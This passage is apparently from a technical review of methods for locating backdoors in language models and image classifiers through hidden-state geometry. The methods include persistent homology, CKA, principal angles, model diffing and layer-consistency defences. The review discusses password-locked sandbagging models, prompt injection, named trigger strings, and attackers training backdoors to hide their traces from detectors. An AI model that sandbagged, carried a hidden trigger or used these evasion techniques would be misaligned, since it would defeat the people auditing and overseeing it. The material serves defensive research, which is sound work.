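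The averages also include triggered requests for which the attack failed. With the trigger at the start of the request, the three attacks on this model had an ASR between 66% and 70%, so about a third of triggered requests did not get the planted response. Separating these from the successes would show whether the move towards the harmless group accompanies the planted behaviour or only the trigger text. Repeating the measurement with a harmless phrase in place of the trigger would also help to answer this.

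### What persistent homology measures

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. Here, each point is one prompt's hidden state at a given layer, and two points are linked if they are closer than some distance ε. At ε = 0, every point is its own group. As ε grows, the groups merge into larger ones, and some links form loops. A loop disappears once ε is large enough for triangles of linked points to fill it. The barcode has one bar for each group or loop, running from the distance where it appears (its birth) to the distance where it merges or fills in (its death).

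In the four-prompt batch used earlier, prompts 3 and 4 link at distance 2 and join the other two at about 2.24. No loop appears, because the triangles that fill it form at that same distance. If a trigger halved the distance of prompts 1 and 2 from the mean, the four points would form a square. Its sides would link at 1.41 and its diagonals at 2, so the barcode would gain a loop that lasts from 1.41 to 2.

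| What the trigger does to the four prompts | CKA | Barcode |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the distance of prompts 1 and 2 from the mean | 0.857 | Gains a loop |
| Doubles every prompt's distance from the mean | 1 | Every bar doubles in length |
| Swaps the positions of prompts 1 and 3 | 0.368 | Unchanged |
| Adds 2 to the third coordinate of all four | 1 | Unchanged |

Barcodes respond to changes in overall scale, which CKA ignores. They can also show changes among close neighbours that hardly affect CKA. They don't need matched rows, but they cannot show which prompts moved or where they moved.

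### Barcodes for injected prompts and a password

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied persistent homology to the last token's hidden states in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main data concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document the model reads as part of its task. This attack requires no backdoor. They also fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to sandbag (perform worse than they can) unless the prompt contained a password. The password is a trigger, but it restores the model's ability instead of setting off harmful behaviour.

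At each layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 hidden states for each condition and summarised each sample's barcode in 41 numbers. The hidden states from injected prompts generally spread out more and formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression.

A simple classifier given the summaries separated clean samples from injected ones perfectly at all five layers reported for Mistral. Each item it classified was a sample of thousands of prompts, which makes even a slight average difference easy to detect, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The samples were not independent either. Drawing 64 of them takes 262,144 prompts per condition, and the whole data set has a little over 62,000, so training and test samples must have shared many prompts. A linear method applied to single hidden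 states was already 99.5% accurate at layer 1 and 100% at the other four.

The number of loops in Mistral differed by about 4 between clean and injected samples at layer 1, by 119 at layer 8 and by 154 to 166 at layers 16, 24 and 32. In Llama 3 8B, the difference for the same attack was 87 at layer 1, fell to 18 at layer 16 and rose to 192 at layer 32.

The password experiment is the closer match to a backdoor. The table gives the average with the password minus the average without it.

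| Layer | Llama 3 8B: number of loops | Llama 3 8B: distance at which loops appear | Mistral 7B: number of loops | Mistral 7B: distance at which loops appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | −0.01 | +27.2 | −0.01 |
| 8 | +27.9 | −0.34 | +14.1 | −0.19 |
| 16 | +135.3 | −0.05 | +10.9 | +0.04 |
| 24 | +61.9 | −0.12 | −0.2 | +0.67 |
| 32 | +28.3 | −0.98 | +9.3 | +14.65 |

In Llama 3, the sandbagging state resembles the injected prompts: it has fewer loops, and they appear at larger distances. Supplying the password reverses this. In Mistral, the pattern holds only in the early layers, and from layer 16 the loops appear at larger distances with the password than without it. Fay and colleagues describe the compression as consistent across both kinds of attack, but it is not consistent in the deeper Mistral layers. The figures also lack any measure of spread, so a difference of 9 or 10 loops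 may not mean much.

To test for sampling error in the injection data, Fay and colleagues compared clean prompts with other clean prompts, injected prompts with other injected prompts, and one mixture of both with another. They used two simpler measures, both based on the change in the last token's hidden state relative to a baseline run. The local dispersion ratio takes each change and its 30 nearest neighbours, and divides the variance outside their first principal component by the variance along it. The other measure is the average cosine distance between changes.

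For the dispersion ratio, the clean-clean and injected-injected differences stayed close to zero, as they should. The mixed differences should also have been close to zero, because Fay and colleagues say they formed the mixed groups by splitting one pool at random, and two random halves of a pool should have the same average. The mixed comparison instead showed systematic differences, which points to a problem with the split or with the measure, although Fay and colleagues read them as a sign that the measure captures real geometry. They also chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and injected prompts, which exaggerates the effect. These controls do not cover the barcodes or the password models.

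In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the dispersion ratio was higher for injected prompts that the model obeyed than for clean prompts, and lower for injected prompts that it refused. Injected prompts that the model ignored resembled the ones it obeyed. The hidden states can therefore change in a similar way whether or not the model acts on the injected text.

Fay and colleagues also plotted each coordinate's value at one layer of Mistral against its value at the next layer and computed the barcode of the resulting points. Clean and injected prompts began to diverge clearly around layer 12. The effect vanished when they shuffled the coordinates, so it depended on matching each coordinate with itself. The layers where this measure varied most across all prompts, ignoring labels, tended to be those where clean and injected prompts differed most (rank correlation 0.78). An investigator with a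 mixed set of unlabelled prompts could use this variation to choose layers to inspect, provided the set contained enough unusual ones.

### Early, middle or late layers

Three other papers find the difference at different depths. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) plots hidden states from toy models with two-word inputs, and the trigger word already forms its own cluster after the first layer. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which studies models that reason in hidden states instead of words, clean and triggered runs stay nearly identical through the first half of the layers and diverge from layer 8 or 10, depending on the task. *CROW* (2024) compares each layer of a language model with the next and reports disruption in the early to middle layers when a backdoored model receives triggered text.

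| Work | Measure | Where the difference appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lemarchant and colleagues | Change in CKA between layers | Strongest around block 7 of 12 |
| Jebreel and colleagues | Cosine with the target class's mean | Widest in the second half |
| Li and colleagues | Average cosine between groups | Little at layer 1, clear by layer 11 of 32 |
| Fay and colleagues, password in Llama 3 | Number of loops | Largest at layer 16 of 32 |
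| *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms* | Plot of two principal components | Visible after layer 1 |
| *Thinking Wrong in Silence* | Divergence of clean and triggered runs | Begins at layer 8 or 10 |
| *CROW* | Cosine between consecutive layers | Early to middle layers |

These results differ on the depth at which models respond to triggers. Some of the disagreement comes from conflating the layer where a difference first appears with the layer where it is largest, which can be much later.

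Token position probably explains the earliest result. The toy models' hidden states come from the second of two words, so the trigger is either at that position or right next to it. In a long prompt that ends in the same words with and without the trigger, any difference at the last token must come through attention. The same backdoor could therefore show up in early layers at the trigger's position but only in later layers at the end of the prompt. Moving the trigger can also change how often it works. For the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" in Llama 2, the attack success rate was 66% at the start of a request and 18% at the end, although Li and colleagues say that position has little effect.

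The type of trigger also matters, at least for images. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the same attack generally gives a fairly similar profile over the layers. The password experiment is a counterexample from language models, because the same training method produced its largest change in the number of loops at layer 16 of Llama 3 and at layer 1 of Mistral. Two triggers with similar profiles may still work differently, since they could push the hidden states in unrelated directions. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to compute the trigger direction for each trigger at every layer and take the cosine between the two.

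The choice of measure can move the peak by half the depth of a network. In Llama 3 with the password as trigger, the number of loops changed most at layer 16, while the distance at which they appeared, measured at the same token position, changed most at layer 32. An unscaled distance, like the raw length of the trigger direction, can be biased towards the last layers. A peak in the drop in CKA or in a principal angle is also hard to interpret alone, and plotting several measures from the same runs would show whether the peak comes from the trigger or from the measure.

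None of the attackers behind these profiles tried to hide their backdoors from the measurement. Jebreel and colleagues did test an attacker who trains the classifier to reduce the angle between triggered and clean pictures at every layer. In a 2024 summary of their work, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, they report that detection fell only slightly and that the model lost enough ordinary accuracy for a user to reject it. This result covers only one attack on one defence. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) warn more generally, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, that an attacker can disguise a model's hidden states so that methods which compare them can't separate clean inputs from triggered ones.

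## Angles between trigger subspaces and other subspaces

Studies of models with planted backdoors often measure the angle between the trigger subspace and a subspace other than the clean batch's. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) compared the trigger subspace with that of the class the attacker wants an image classifier to choose. Kim and Lee compared an attacker's trigger with a defender's, and Kim and colleagues compared backdoors with a language model's tendency to refuse requests. All three started from the change a trigger causes in the hidden states (triggered minus clean), whereas the angles described earlier compare the triggered and clean batches directly.

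| Work | Trigger side | Other side | Layer | *k* | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | Differences between triggered and clean images | Target-class subspace | Last before classification | Apparently 9; other side not stated | None |
| Kim and Lee | Differences caused by the attacker's trigger | Differences caused by the defender's triggers | Last, at the end of the input | 2 on each side | 100 random draws, for overlap but not for angles |
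| Kim and colleagues | Mean difference (one direction) | Refusal directions | Average over the edited layers, normally 12 to 34 | 1 against 1 to 10 | None |

These angles show what the trigger's effect resembles, but they must be compared across layers to show anything about where it arises. Only Kim and colleagues computed them at more than one layer.

### The target class in image classifiers

Yu trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Four triggers each made it classify pictures as aeroplanes. BadNets is a 5-by-5-pixel patch in the corner, Blended mixes a pattern into the whole picture, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and SIG overlays a wave. Yu did not centre the differences before taking their main directions, so those directions also reflect any uniform shift.

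| Trigger | Smallest angle | Mean angle | Cosine between first trigger direction and target-class weights | ASR after removing that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.5° | 7.5° | 0.960 | 13.9% |
| WaNet | 1.7° | 3.5° | 0.967 | 68.3% |
| Blended | 1.0° | 3.1° | 0.961 | 88.8% |
| SIG | 1.7° | 4.4° | 0.928 | 94.1% |

The angles come from one training run and the attack success rates from three. The final layer multiplies a hidden state by the target-class weights to get the score for "aeroplane".

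These angles are far smaller than chance would give. If both subspaces have nine dimensions, random ones in this 512-dimensional space would be more than 80° apart on average. But a working backdoor would almost inevitably produce small angles at this layer. The trigger moves pictures from nine classes towards the aeroplanes, so the differences roughly span the nine directions from the average aeroplane to the average of each other class. A subspace that captures how the classes differ would contain those directions, however the trigger works inside the network. The differences between clean cats and clean aeroplanes in an unpoisoned network would probably give small angles too, and would be a more demanding baseline than random subspaces.

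Yu infers that projecting the trigger out can harm the target class, here aeroplanes. Projection replaces each hidden state *h* with $h - (u^\top h)u$, where *u* is the trigger's first direction. Because *u* is nearly parallel to the target-class weights, the edit also removes much of what identifies a real aeroplane. Averaged over the four triggers, accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 96.9% to 76.5%. Overall accuracy fell by only one or two points because aeroplanes are a tenth of the pictures. A defender who checked only overall accuracy could therefore miss the drop on aeroplanes.

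The projection often failed to stop the attack as well. Let *m* be the target's lead over the next-best class for a triggered picture, $\delta_t$ the amount by which projection lowers the target's score, and $\delta_o$ the amount by which it raises the best score among the others. The prediction changes when

$$m < \delta_t + \delta_o.$$

The average of $m - (\delta_t + \delta_o)$ ranged from −0.67 for BadNets to 0.75 for SIG. Across 12 models, it had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of predictions that changed. Yu treats this as the explanation for the failures, but a strong correlation was almost guaranteed because the inequality only restates what it means for a prediction to change. The inequality does show why the angle was a poor guide, since an angle measures the orientation of the trigger's effect but not the size of the target's lead. BadNets had the largest angles of the four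 triggers, yet projection worked best on it.

### How the change spreads through the image

Yu also measured the trigger's effect at an early block and the last block of the network, without using angles or CKA. The concentration score is high when the change is confined to a few image positions and near zero when it is spread over all of them.

| Trigger | Concentration, early block | Concentration, last block | Relative size of change, early block | Relative size of change, last block |
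|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| WaNet | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Blended | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.80 | 1.63 |
| SIG | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.33 | 1.81 |

The BadNets patch starts as a local change and becomes diffuse by the last block, while Blended and SIG are diffuse throughout. However, the figure of 0.001 is uncertain because it comes from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives 0.330 for the same block, which would mean the patch's effect was still partly concentrated there.

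When CKA or principal angles are computed on such a network, averaging the early hidden states over all positions would dilute the patch's effect far more than that of a wave across the whole picture, because the patch covers only 25 of the 1,024 pixels. The averaging could hide an early response to the patch and make the network appear to respond late. Keeping the positions separate, or using only the corner that contains the patch, would avoid this.

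Relative to the clean hidden states, all four changes were larger at the last block than at the early one. Only two blocks were reported, so the growth cannot be assigned to particular layers.

### An attacker's trigger and a defender's

In Kim and Lee's defence, Defensive Poisoning, the defender does not know the attacker's trigger, so they plant four extra backdoors of their own. Each pairs a trigger, such as "mn", with a fixed string of random words. This is meant to make the model process all the triggers, including the attacker's, in a similar way. The defender then trains the model to ignore the triggers they added, which should disable the attacker's backdoor too. After both stages, the attack success rate was usually below 4%.

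The angles were measured in Llama2-7B between the two stages, when all the backdoors still worked. Each trigger's subspace consists of two principal components of the differences between the triggered and clean hidden states at the end of the input, taken over 218 prompts. The first principal angle between the attacker's and defender's subspaces averaged 33.392° when the attacker's backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests and 44.883° when it made the model rude. For individual attacks, this angle ranged from 27° to 55°. The second principal angle could be much larger.

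They computed a random baseline for a related quantity, the share of one trigger's squared shift that lies inside the other trigger's subspace. This share averaged 0.368 for the refusal backdoors and 0.254 for the rude ones, compared with at most about 0.001 for 100 random subspaces. They did not compute one for the angle, but with *k* = 2 and 4,096 dimensions it would be about 88°.

Random subspaces are too easy a comparison, because real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions and almost any change to a prompt shifts them somewhat along those directions. Kim and Lee measured this effect using harmless text as a control. They replaced the attacker's rare token "cf" with "zxfv" and the trigger sentence with "David loves soccer.", and they paraphrased the prompts for the two attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style. The table gives the share of each shift that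 lies inside the attacker's subspace.

| Attacker's trigger | Defender's triggers, rude | Harmless change, rude | Defender's triggers, refusal | Harmless change, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.467 | 0.438 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.240 | 0.261 | 0.377 | 0.349 |
| Sentence structure | 0.292 | 0.162 | 0.389 | 0.135 |
| Writing style | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.280 | 0.132 |

For the rare-token and fixed-sentence attacks, harmless text overlaps with the attacker's subspace about as much as the defender's triggers do. The difference is clear only for the other two attacks. Even for those two, the control does not establish that the defence brought the subspaces together, because showing this would require the same measurement in a model without the defender's backdoors.

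The harmless text, "zxfv", may also have partly set off a backdoor. Kim and Lee found that a model given six defensive triggers became more vulnerable to the attacker's, and they suggest that it had learned to react to any odd pattern. Four triggers might have had a milder version of this effect.

None of this shows where the shared processing happens. The last hidden state of the input determines the first word of the answer, so two triggers that lead to similar answers are likely to have similar effects on that state, even if the first 31 layers processed them differently. Kim and Lee report that triggers on the two sides usually produced the same broad kind of behaviour. If Kim and Lee centred the shifts before finding the principal components, their subspaces may also leave out the trigger direction.

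### Backdoors and refusal

Kim and colleagues tested their weight edit, which removes a known backdoor while preserving refusal, on backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which each have about 4 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model insult the user (sentiment steering), one made it insert a secret key into code, and one made it refuse ordinary requests (targeted refusal).

Their refusal subspace starts with the mean difference between refused and answered harmful requests. Further directions capture how that difference varies between pairs of responses. To check that the first four directions affect refusal, they removed those directions from one middle layer of a backdoored Gemma and tested it on 128 harmful requests it had previously refused. The refusal rate fell from 95% to 18%. Removing equally large random components lowered it to between 56% and 81%.

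They report the cosine between the backdoor direction and the nearest direction in the refusal subspace:

| Backdoor | Gemma, rank 1 | Gemma, rank 4 | Qwen, rank 1 | Qwen, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A cosine of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of 84°, and 0.86 to one of 31°. For hidden states with about 2,500 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.02 with a rank-one subspace and 0.04 with a rank-four subspace, so the cosine rises with rank by much more than a larger subspace alone would produce. Going from rank four to rank ten raised the cosine by only between 0.03 and 0.11.

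The high overlap for targeted refusal is partly built into the measurement. Kim and colleagues average the hidden states over the model's responses, and in this attack the triggered responses are refusals while the clean ones are not. The difference would therefore point towards refusal whatever the trigger did in earlier layers. They recognise the problem, and for removing this backdoor they use another estimate, in which the model reads the same ordinary response after the clean prompt and after the triggered one. Since the response is identical, the difference has to come from the trigger. This would be a good design for locating a backdoor too. (The rank-four figure for Qwen is 0.73 elsewhere in the paper, perhaps because of the two estimates.)

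Removing the sentiment-steering backdoor from Gemma shows what the overlap can cost. Before the edit, the attack success rate was 100%.

| Refusal directions protected | ASR after removal | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| One | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Four | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Here the single refusal direction predicted the damage poorly. At a cosine of 0.11, the backdoor looks almost perpendicular to refusal, yet removing it without protection made the model noticeably less safe. The full method also edits the layers in order and corrects for earlier edits. Leaving out either step changed the rise by about one point, or fewer than ten of the 749 test prompts, so the value of these steps is less certain than that of protecting four directions. The ablations cover only sentiment steering, so it is unclear whether unprotected removal would do less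 harm for code injection, where the overlap is smaller.

Protecting refusal makes a refusal backdoor harder to remove. On Qwen, the method left attack success rates of 11.5% and 15.5% for the two targeted-refusal attacks, compared with 2% or less for the other four.

Kim and colleagues' results are at best weak evidence of which layers respond to the trigger. In Gemma, the trigger's effect on the mean hidden state strengthens from the middle layers onwards. Editing layers 12 to 34 reduced the attack success rate to 3%. Editing layers 1 to 22 reduced it to zero but also reduced general ability more. Both ranges include layers 12 to 22, where the edit may matter most, but no experiment edited those layers alone.

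The choice of token position had a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues estimated the backdoor direction from the last token of the prompt instead of the whole response, removing it left the attack success rate at 100% in Gemma but 9% in Qwen. A subspace measured at the end of the prompt, as in Kim and Lee's experiment, may therefore miss the directions that sustain the behaviour during the response.

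### Do clean and poisoned inputs occupy different subspaces?

Some defences assume that clean and poisoned images lie near different subspaces. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that, in the last layer of an image classifier, images that truly belong to the target class lie near one linear subspace and poisoned images with the same label lie near another, even if the two sets of points overlap. The reasoning is that the network recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but classifies a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the trigger.

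Their method removes the main subspace *P* of all the images labelled as the target class and looks for images that share a pattern in what remains. With one image per row of *X*, measured from a clean average, it finds the weights *a* that maximise

$$\lVert (I - PP^\top) X^\top a \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert a \rVert = 1.$$

If the poisoned images lie partly outside *P* in a common direction, they receive larger weights than the clean ones. In tests on photographs and traffic signs, the method identified 95% to 99% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% to 13% of clean ones. When there were only 5% as many poisoned images as clean ones, the score for the infected class fell below the detection threshold.

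Wang and colleagues did not measure the angles between the two subspaces. They showed that each group is nearly flat by comparing straight-line distances between its points with distances along the surface the points form, but two flat groups can lie in the same plane. They also trained a linear classifier to separate the groups, with 68% to 77% accuracy. That accuracy does not show whether the subspaces differ. A linear classifier can easily separate two clusters on a single line, which share a subspace, but it performs poorly on points spread along two lines that cross at their centres, which occupy different subspaces.

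The method's success is better evidence, but it could have another explanation. If every poisoned image had the same extra vector *b* added to its hidden state, and part of *b* lay outside *P*, the method would detect the poisoned images even though the two groups had the same subspace after centring.

The assumption could still hold despite Yu's small angles, which put the trigger's effect almost entirely inside the target-class subspace. The angles are based on differences between triggered and clean pictures, and those differences include the loss of whatever made a cat look like a cat. They do not show that triggered cats end up with the same hidden states as real aeroplanes.

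Another of Yu's experiments flagged a picture when its hidden state lay unusually far from the clean average, giving more weight to directions in which clean pictures vary little. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, this caught 93% of triggered pictures in ResNet-18. It caught only 10% in VGG16-BN and 27% in EfficientNet-B0, although the backdoors in both networks worked almost every time. Either backdoored networks do not all separate triggered pictures from clean ones as ResNet-18 does, or this distance does not always detect the separation.

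Among the language-model results, targeted refusal comes closest to testing whether trigger subspaces are separate from other subspaces. Triggered responses lay as far into the refusal subspace as Gemma's responses to harmful requests, but the two groups were still separate along the backdoor direction. The language-switching trigger in Gaperon seems to be a clearer case of separation, because its path through the middle layers is orthogonal to the direction for ordinary French.

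The evidence supports a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' assumption, namely that poisoned inputs often share most of the target behaviour's directions by the last layer and differ in a smaller component, which may be only a shift. A direct test would compare real aeroplanes with triggered pictures that the network classifies as aeroplanes. At every layer, it would compute the principal angles between the two centred batches and the distance between their means before centring, using random halves of the real aeroplanes as a baseline.

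## Comparing a suspect model with a reference, and one layer with the next

An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't build a triggered batch, but can compare the suspect model with a reference model on ordinary prompts, or compare each layer of the suspect model with the next. They can also search for inputs on which two models disagree, hoping that the trigger is among them.

The measures an auditor can use depend on whether the two sets of hidden states share coordinates. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the coordinates of the public model it came from, so an auditor can subtract one model's hidden states from the other's or measure feature-space principal angles between them. Models trained from different random initialisations share no coordinates, so the auditor can use only CKA and prompt-space angles. Consecutive layers of one model share the residual stream, so the auditor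 can also compute the cosine between a prompt's hidden states at, say, layers 12 and 13.

### Reconstructing a trigger from two models

*Lie Detector* considers a customer who pays two companies to train the same model and trusts neither. The customer has clean data but no model known to be clean. The method searches for a patch that could be a trigger, using a mask *m* that selects pixels and a pattern *p* that fills them:

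$$x' = m \odot p + (1-m)\odot x.$$

Here *x* is a clean image, *x'* is the altered one, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The search adjusts *m* and *p* over about 1,000 images. The patch should push the output towards a target, stay small, and make the two models' hidden states as different as possible, as measured by 1 − CKA. (The printed objective adds 1 − CKA to a total that the search minimises, which would make the models look more alike. The sign is presumably a misprint, because the text describes the opposite.)

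Two separately trained classifiers disagree on some altered images even when both are clean, so the search can also find patches that nobody planted. A second step therefore fine-tunes each model on a tenth of the clean data. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the customer treats the model as backdoored.

The method reportedly detected 97.5% to 100% of backdoored ResNet-18 image classifiers across three attacks and two datasets, and wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean models. For LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, it detected 90% to 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean ones. In a separate test on six architectures, the search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. Adding the fine-tuning step reduced this to zero without lowering the detection rate.

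The fine-tuning step would miss a backdoor that survives clean training. In the comparisons in *CROW*, a defence for language models, ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples lowered the attack success rate by less than 20 points for nine of the 15 refusal backdoors tested, and raised it for some. The customer's test uses a tenth of a full training set, which is usually much more than 100 examples, so it might miss fewer backdoors.

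*Lie Detector* also gives CKA by layer, apparently between two models on triggered inputs. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions.

| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

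The gap between the clean and backdoored models is largest at layer 4, which is why the method computes its CKA term there. Layer 4 is a sensible choice for detection, but the large gap there is weak evidence about where the backdoor acts, since the gap is already 0.17 in ResNet-18 and 0.22 in CLIP at layer 2. It grows most between layers 2 and 3 in ResNet-18 and between layers 1 and 2 in CLIP. Differences in earlier layers carry through to later ones, and the last layers have to differ because the two models produce different outputs.

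### Does CKA track what models do?

The justification for the CKA term is a "theorem" that two models' agreement on a task is proportional to the CKA between their representations. The main text gives no proof, and the claim is false in general. Davari and colleagues changed a classifier's CKA values while hardly changing its accuracy, and Ding and colleagues found that CKA barely correlated with accuracy on difficult questions.

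An even simpler counterexample is a clean ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier and a backdoored copy. The only difference is that a late layer of the copy adds a large constant vector when the trigger is present, which forces the answer "aeroplane". On triggered pictures, the two models agree only about real aeroplanes, a tenth of the total. Yet CKA between them on those pictures is exactly 1 at the layer that adds the vector, because centring removes it. A search guided by CKA at that layer would therefore get no signal from the true trigger.

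The low scores at layer 4 suggest that the triggers in these experiments did not act as a uniform shift. One possible reason is that a backdoor that sends every picture to one class removes most of the differences between classes, so the pictures are arranged differently, according to the differences that remain.

The method could work without the theorem, as long as real triggers usually lower CKA between the two models more than other patches do. The component test removes the fine-tuning step but never the CKA term, so it is unclear how much CKA adds to the part of the search that looks for a consistent target output. *Lie Detector* reports that CKA worked better than CCA, SVCCA or cosine similarity in the same role. None of these measures would help much if both companies had planted the same backdoor, because the two models might then process the trigger alike.

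### A suspect and the model it came from

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an auditor often has the original, called the base model. Model diffing is the study of what changed between the two. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several model-diffing methods on five backdoors planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. One backdoor made the model include facts about whales in its answers when the prompt contained "«DEPLOY-7»".

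They compared the suspect with the base model in three ways, none of which needs the trigger:

- *Hidden states.* They averaged each model's hidden states over 10,000 ordinary texts, at each of the first five tokens, and subtracted one average from the other.
- *Outputs.* They counted which words the fine-tuning most often made more likely on 1,000 ordinary texts.
- *Weights.* They took the main directions of the change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream.

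For each direction in the hidden states, they then ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly they estimated the direction would promote each word. The score is the rank, out of 72,558, of a word that names the backdoor. A real auditor would not know this word and would have to read the lists from the top.

The difference between the suspect and reference models' average hidden states is calculated like a trigger direction, except that the two batches differ in the model instead of the prompts. Centring removes this difference, so CKA would not detect it even if it pointed towards "whale".

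It did point there, although the backdoored model did not mention whales on any of the ordinary test prompts. A dormant backdoor can therefore leave a trace in the hidden states on clean text. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table gives the best rank that any whale word reached under the most successful method of converting directions to words.

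| Comparison with the base model | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to hide its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 |
| Hidden states | 2 | 368 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 |

The penalty hid the backdoor from the comparisons that use ordinary text but not from the comparison of weights. Other modifications have the opposite effect, and no method resisted both kinds of modification.

Comparing a backdoored model with its base model reveals what fine-tuning changed, which may not be the backdoor. To separate the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The control mattered most for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests containing "BadMagic". One version was trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to each weight matrix. When its weights were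 compared with the base model's, refusal words ranked near the top, which would have looked like a detection without the control. But they ranked just as high for the control, which had no backdoor.

The same problem affected a method that tries to find the trigger by looking for tokens whose hidden states match the changes in the weights that read the residual stream. The trigger ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to read it. Outside investigators usually can't build such a control because they don't have the training prompts.

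A base model is also useful when the trigger is already known. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) gave identical triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored version. Because the text was the same, any difference in the hidden states must come from the weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and ranked the features by their average change between the two models.

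Mahmoud and colleagues attribute these changes to the weights that implement the backdoor. Some may come from other effects of fine-tuning, which would also appear on clean prompts. Subtracting the change measured on clean prompts would leave the interaction between trigger and weights, which Zeng and colleagues calculated for outputs. That interaction would still include whatever a control model learns about recognising the trigger without acting on it.

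In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. Features that respond to fine-tuning in general could also recur across backdoors, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested the features by intervention as well.

### Three suspects in a public challenge

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public challenge to find the triggers of backdoored language models. Three of the models were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, and entrants could query their activations through an online service. One entrant gave pairs of these models the same 55 harmless prompts and computed CKA between their activations at four of the 61 layers.

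Models 1 and 2 resembled each other more than either resembled model 3. At layer 20, CKA for the output of the attention part was 0.93 between models 1 and 2, and 0.56 and 0.53 for the pairs that included model 3. By layer 40, all three pairs scored above 0.92. All three models had backdoors, so model 3's lower scores at layer 20 don't identify it as the only backdoored model. The lengths of the activations suggested a different grouping, with models 2 and 3 closer together.

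The entrant eventually identified one backdoor by comparing weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Only the attention matrices had changed, and in layers 3 to 5 of model 1 the main directions of the changes matched tokens containing "O" and ".". When given a small grid of these characters, the model simulated Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. The entrant did not find the triggers for models 2 and 3.

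CKA for the attention output was lowest at layer 5, one of the layers that had revealed model 1's backdoor. But it was lowest there for every pair of models, including models 2 and 3, so the low score was not specific to model 1's backdoor. The comparison also covered only four layers and 55 harmless prompts. The standard CKA score can be inflated with so few prompts, and the backdoors were presumably inactive on all of them.

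### Consistency between neighbouring layers

An investigator with only one model can still compare its layers with one another. *CROW* rests on the observation that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, while a trigger in a backdoored model disrupts the sequence. For a text of *T* tokens, it measures the inconsistency at layer ℓ as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-\cos(h_{\ell,t},\,h_{\ell-1,t})\bigr),$$

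where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token *t* after layer ℓ.

The evidence for the observation comes from Llama-2-7B, with one backdoor that changed the sentiment of its answers and another that made it refuse requests. When a clean and a backdoored model were each given clean and triggered text, the backdoored model showed marked disruption in the early to middle layers, while the clean model's curve barely fluctuated.

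This cosine and CKA respond to different changes. If a layer adds the same vector to every hidden state, CKA between that layer and the one before stays at 1, but the cosine usually falls. The cosine also depends on the length of the hidden state. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 2 to a hidden state of length 4 gives a cosine of 0.894, but adding it to one of length 40 gives 0.999. If hidden states grow with depth, the same addition will lower the cosine much more in an early layer than in a late one, which might explain part of the result.

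Without using any triggers, the defence alters the input vectors in whatever way most increases the inconsistency between layers, then fine-tunes the model to keep its layers consistent despite the alteration. For five refusal backdoors in Mistral-7B, this reduced the average attack success rate from 85.3% to 1.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 78.4%. The defence used 100 clean examples and took under four minutes on one graphics processor. The average helpfulness score fell from 5.18 to 4.54 out of 10.

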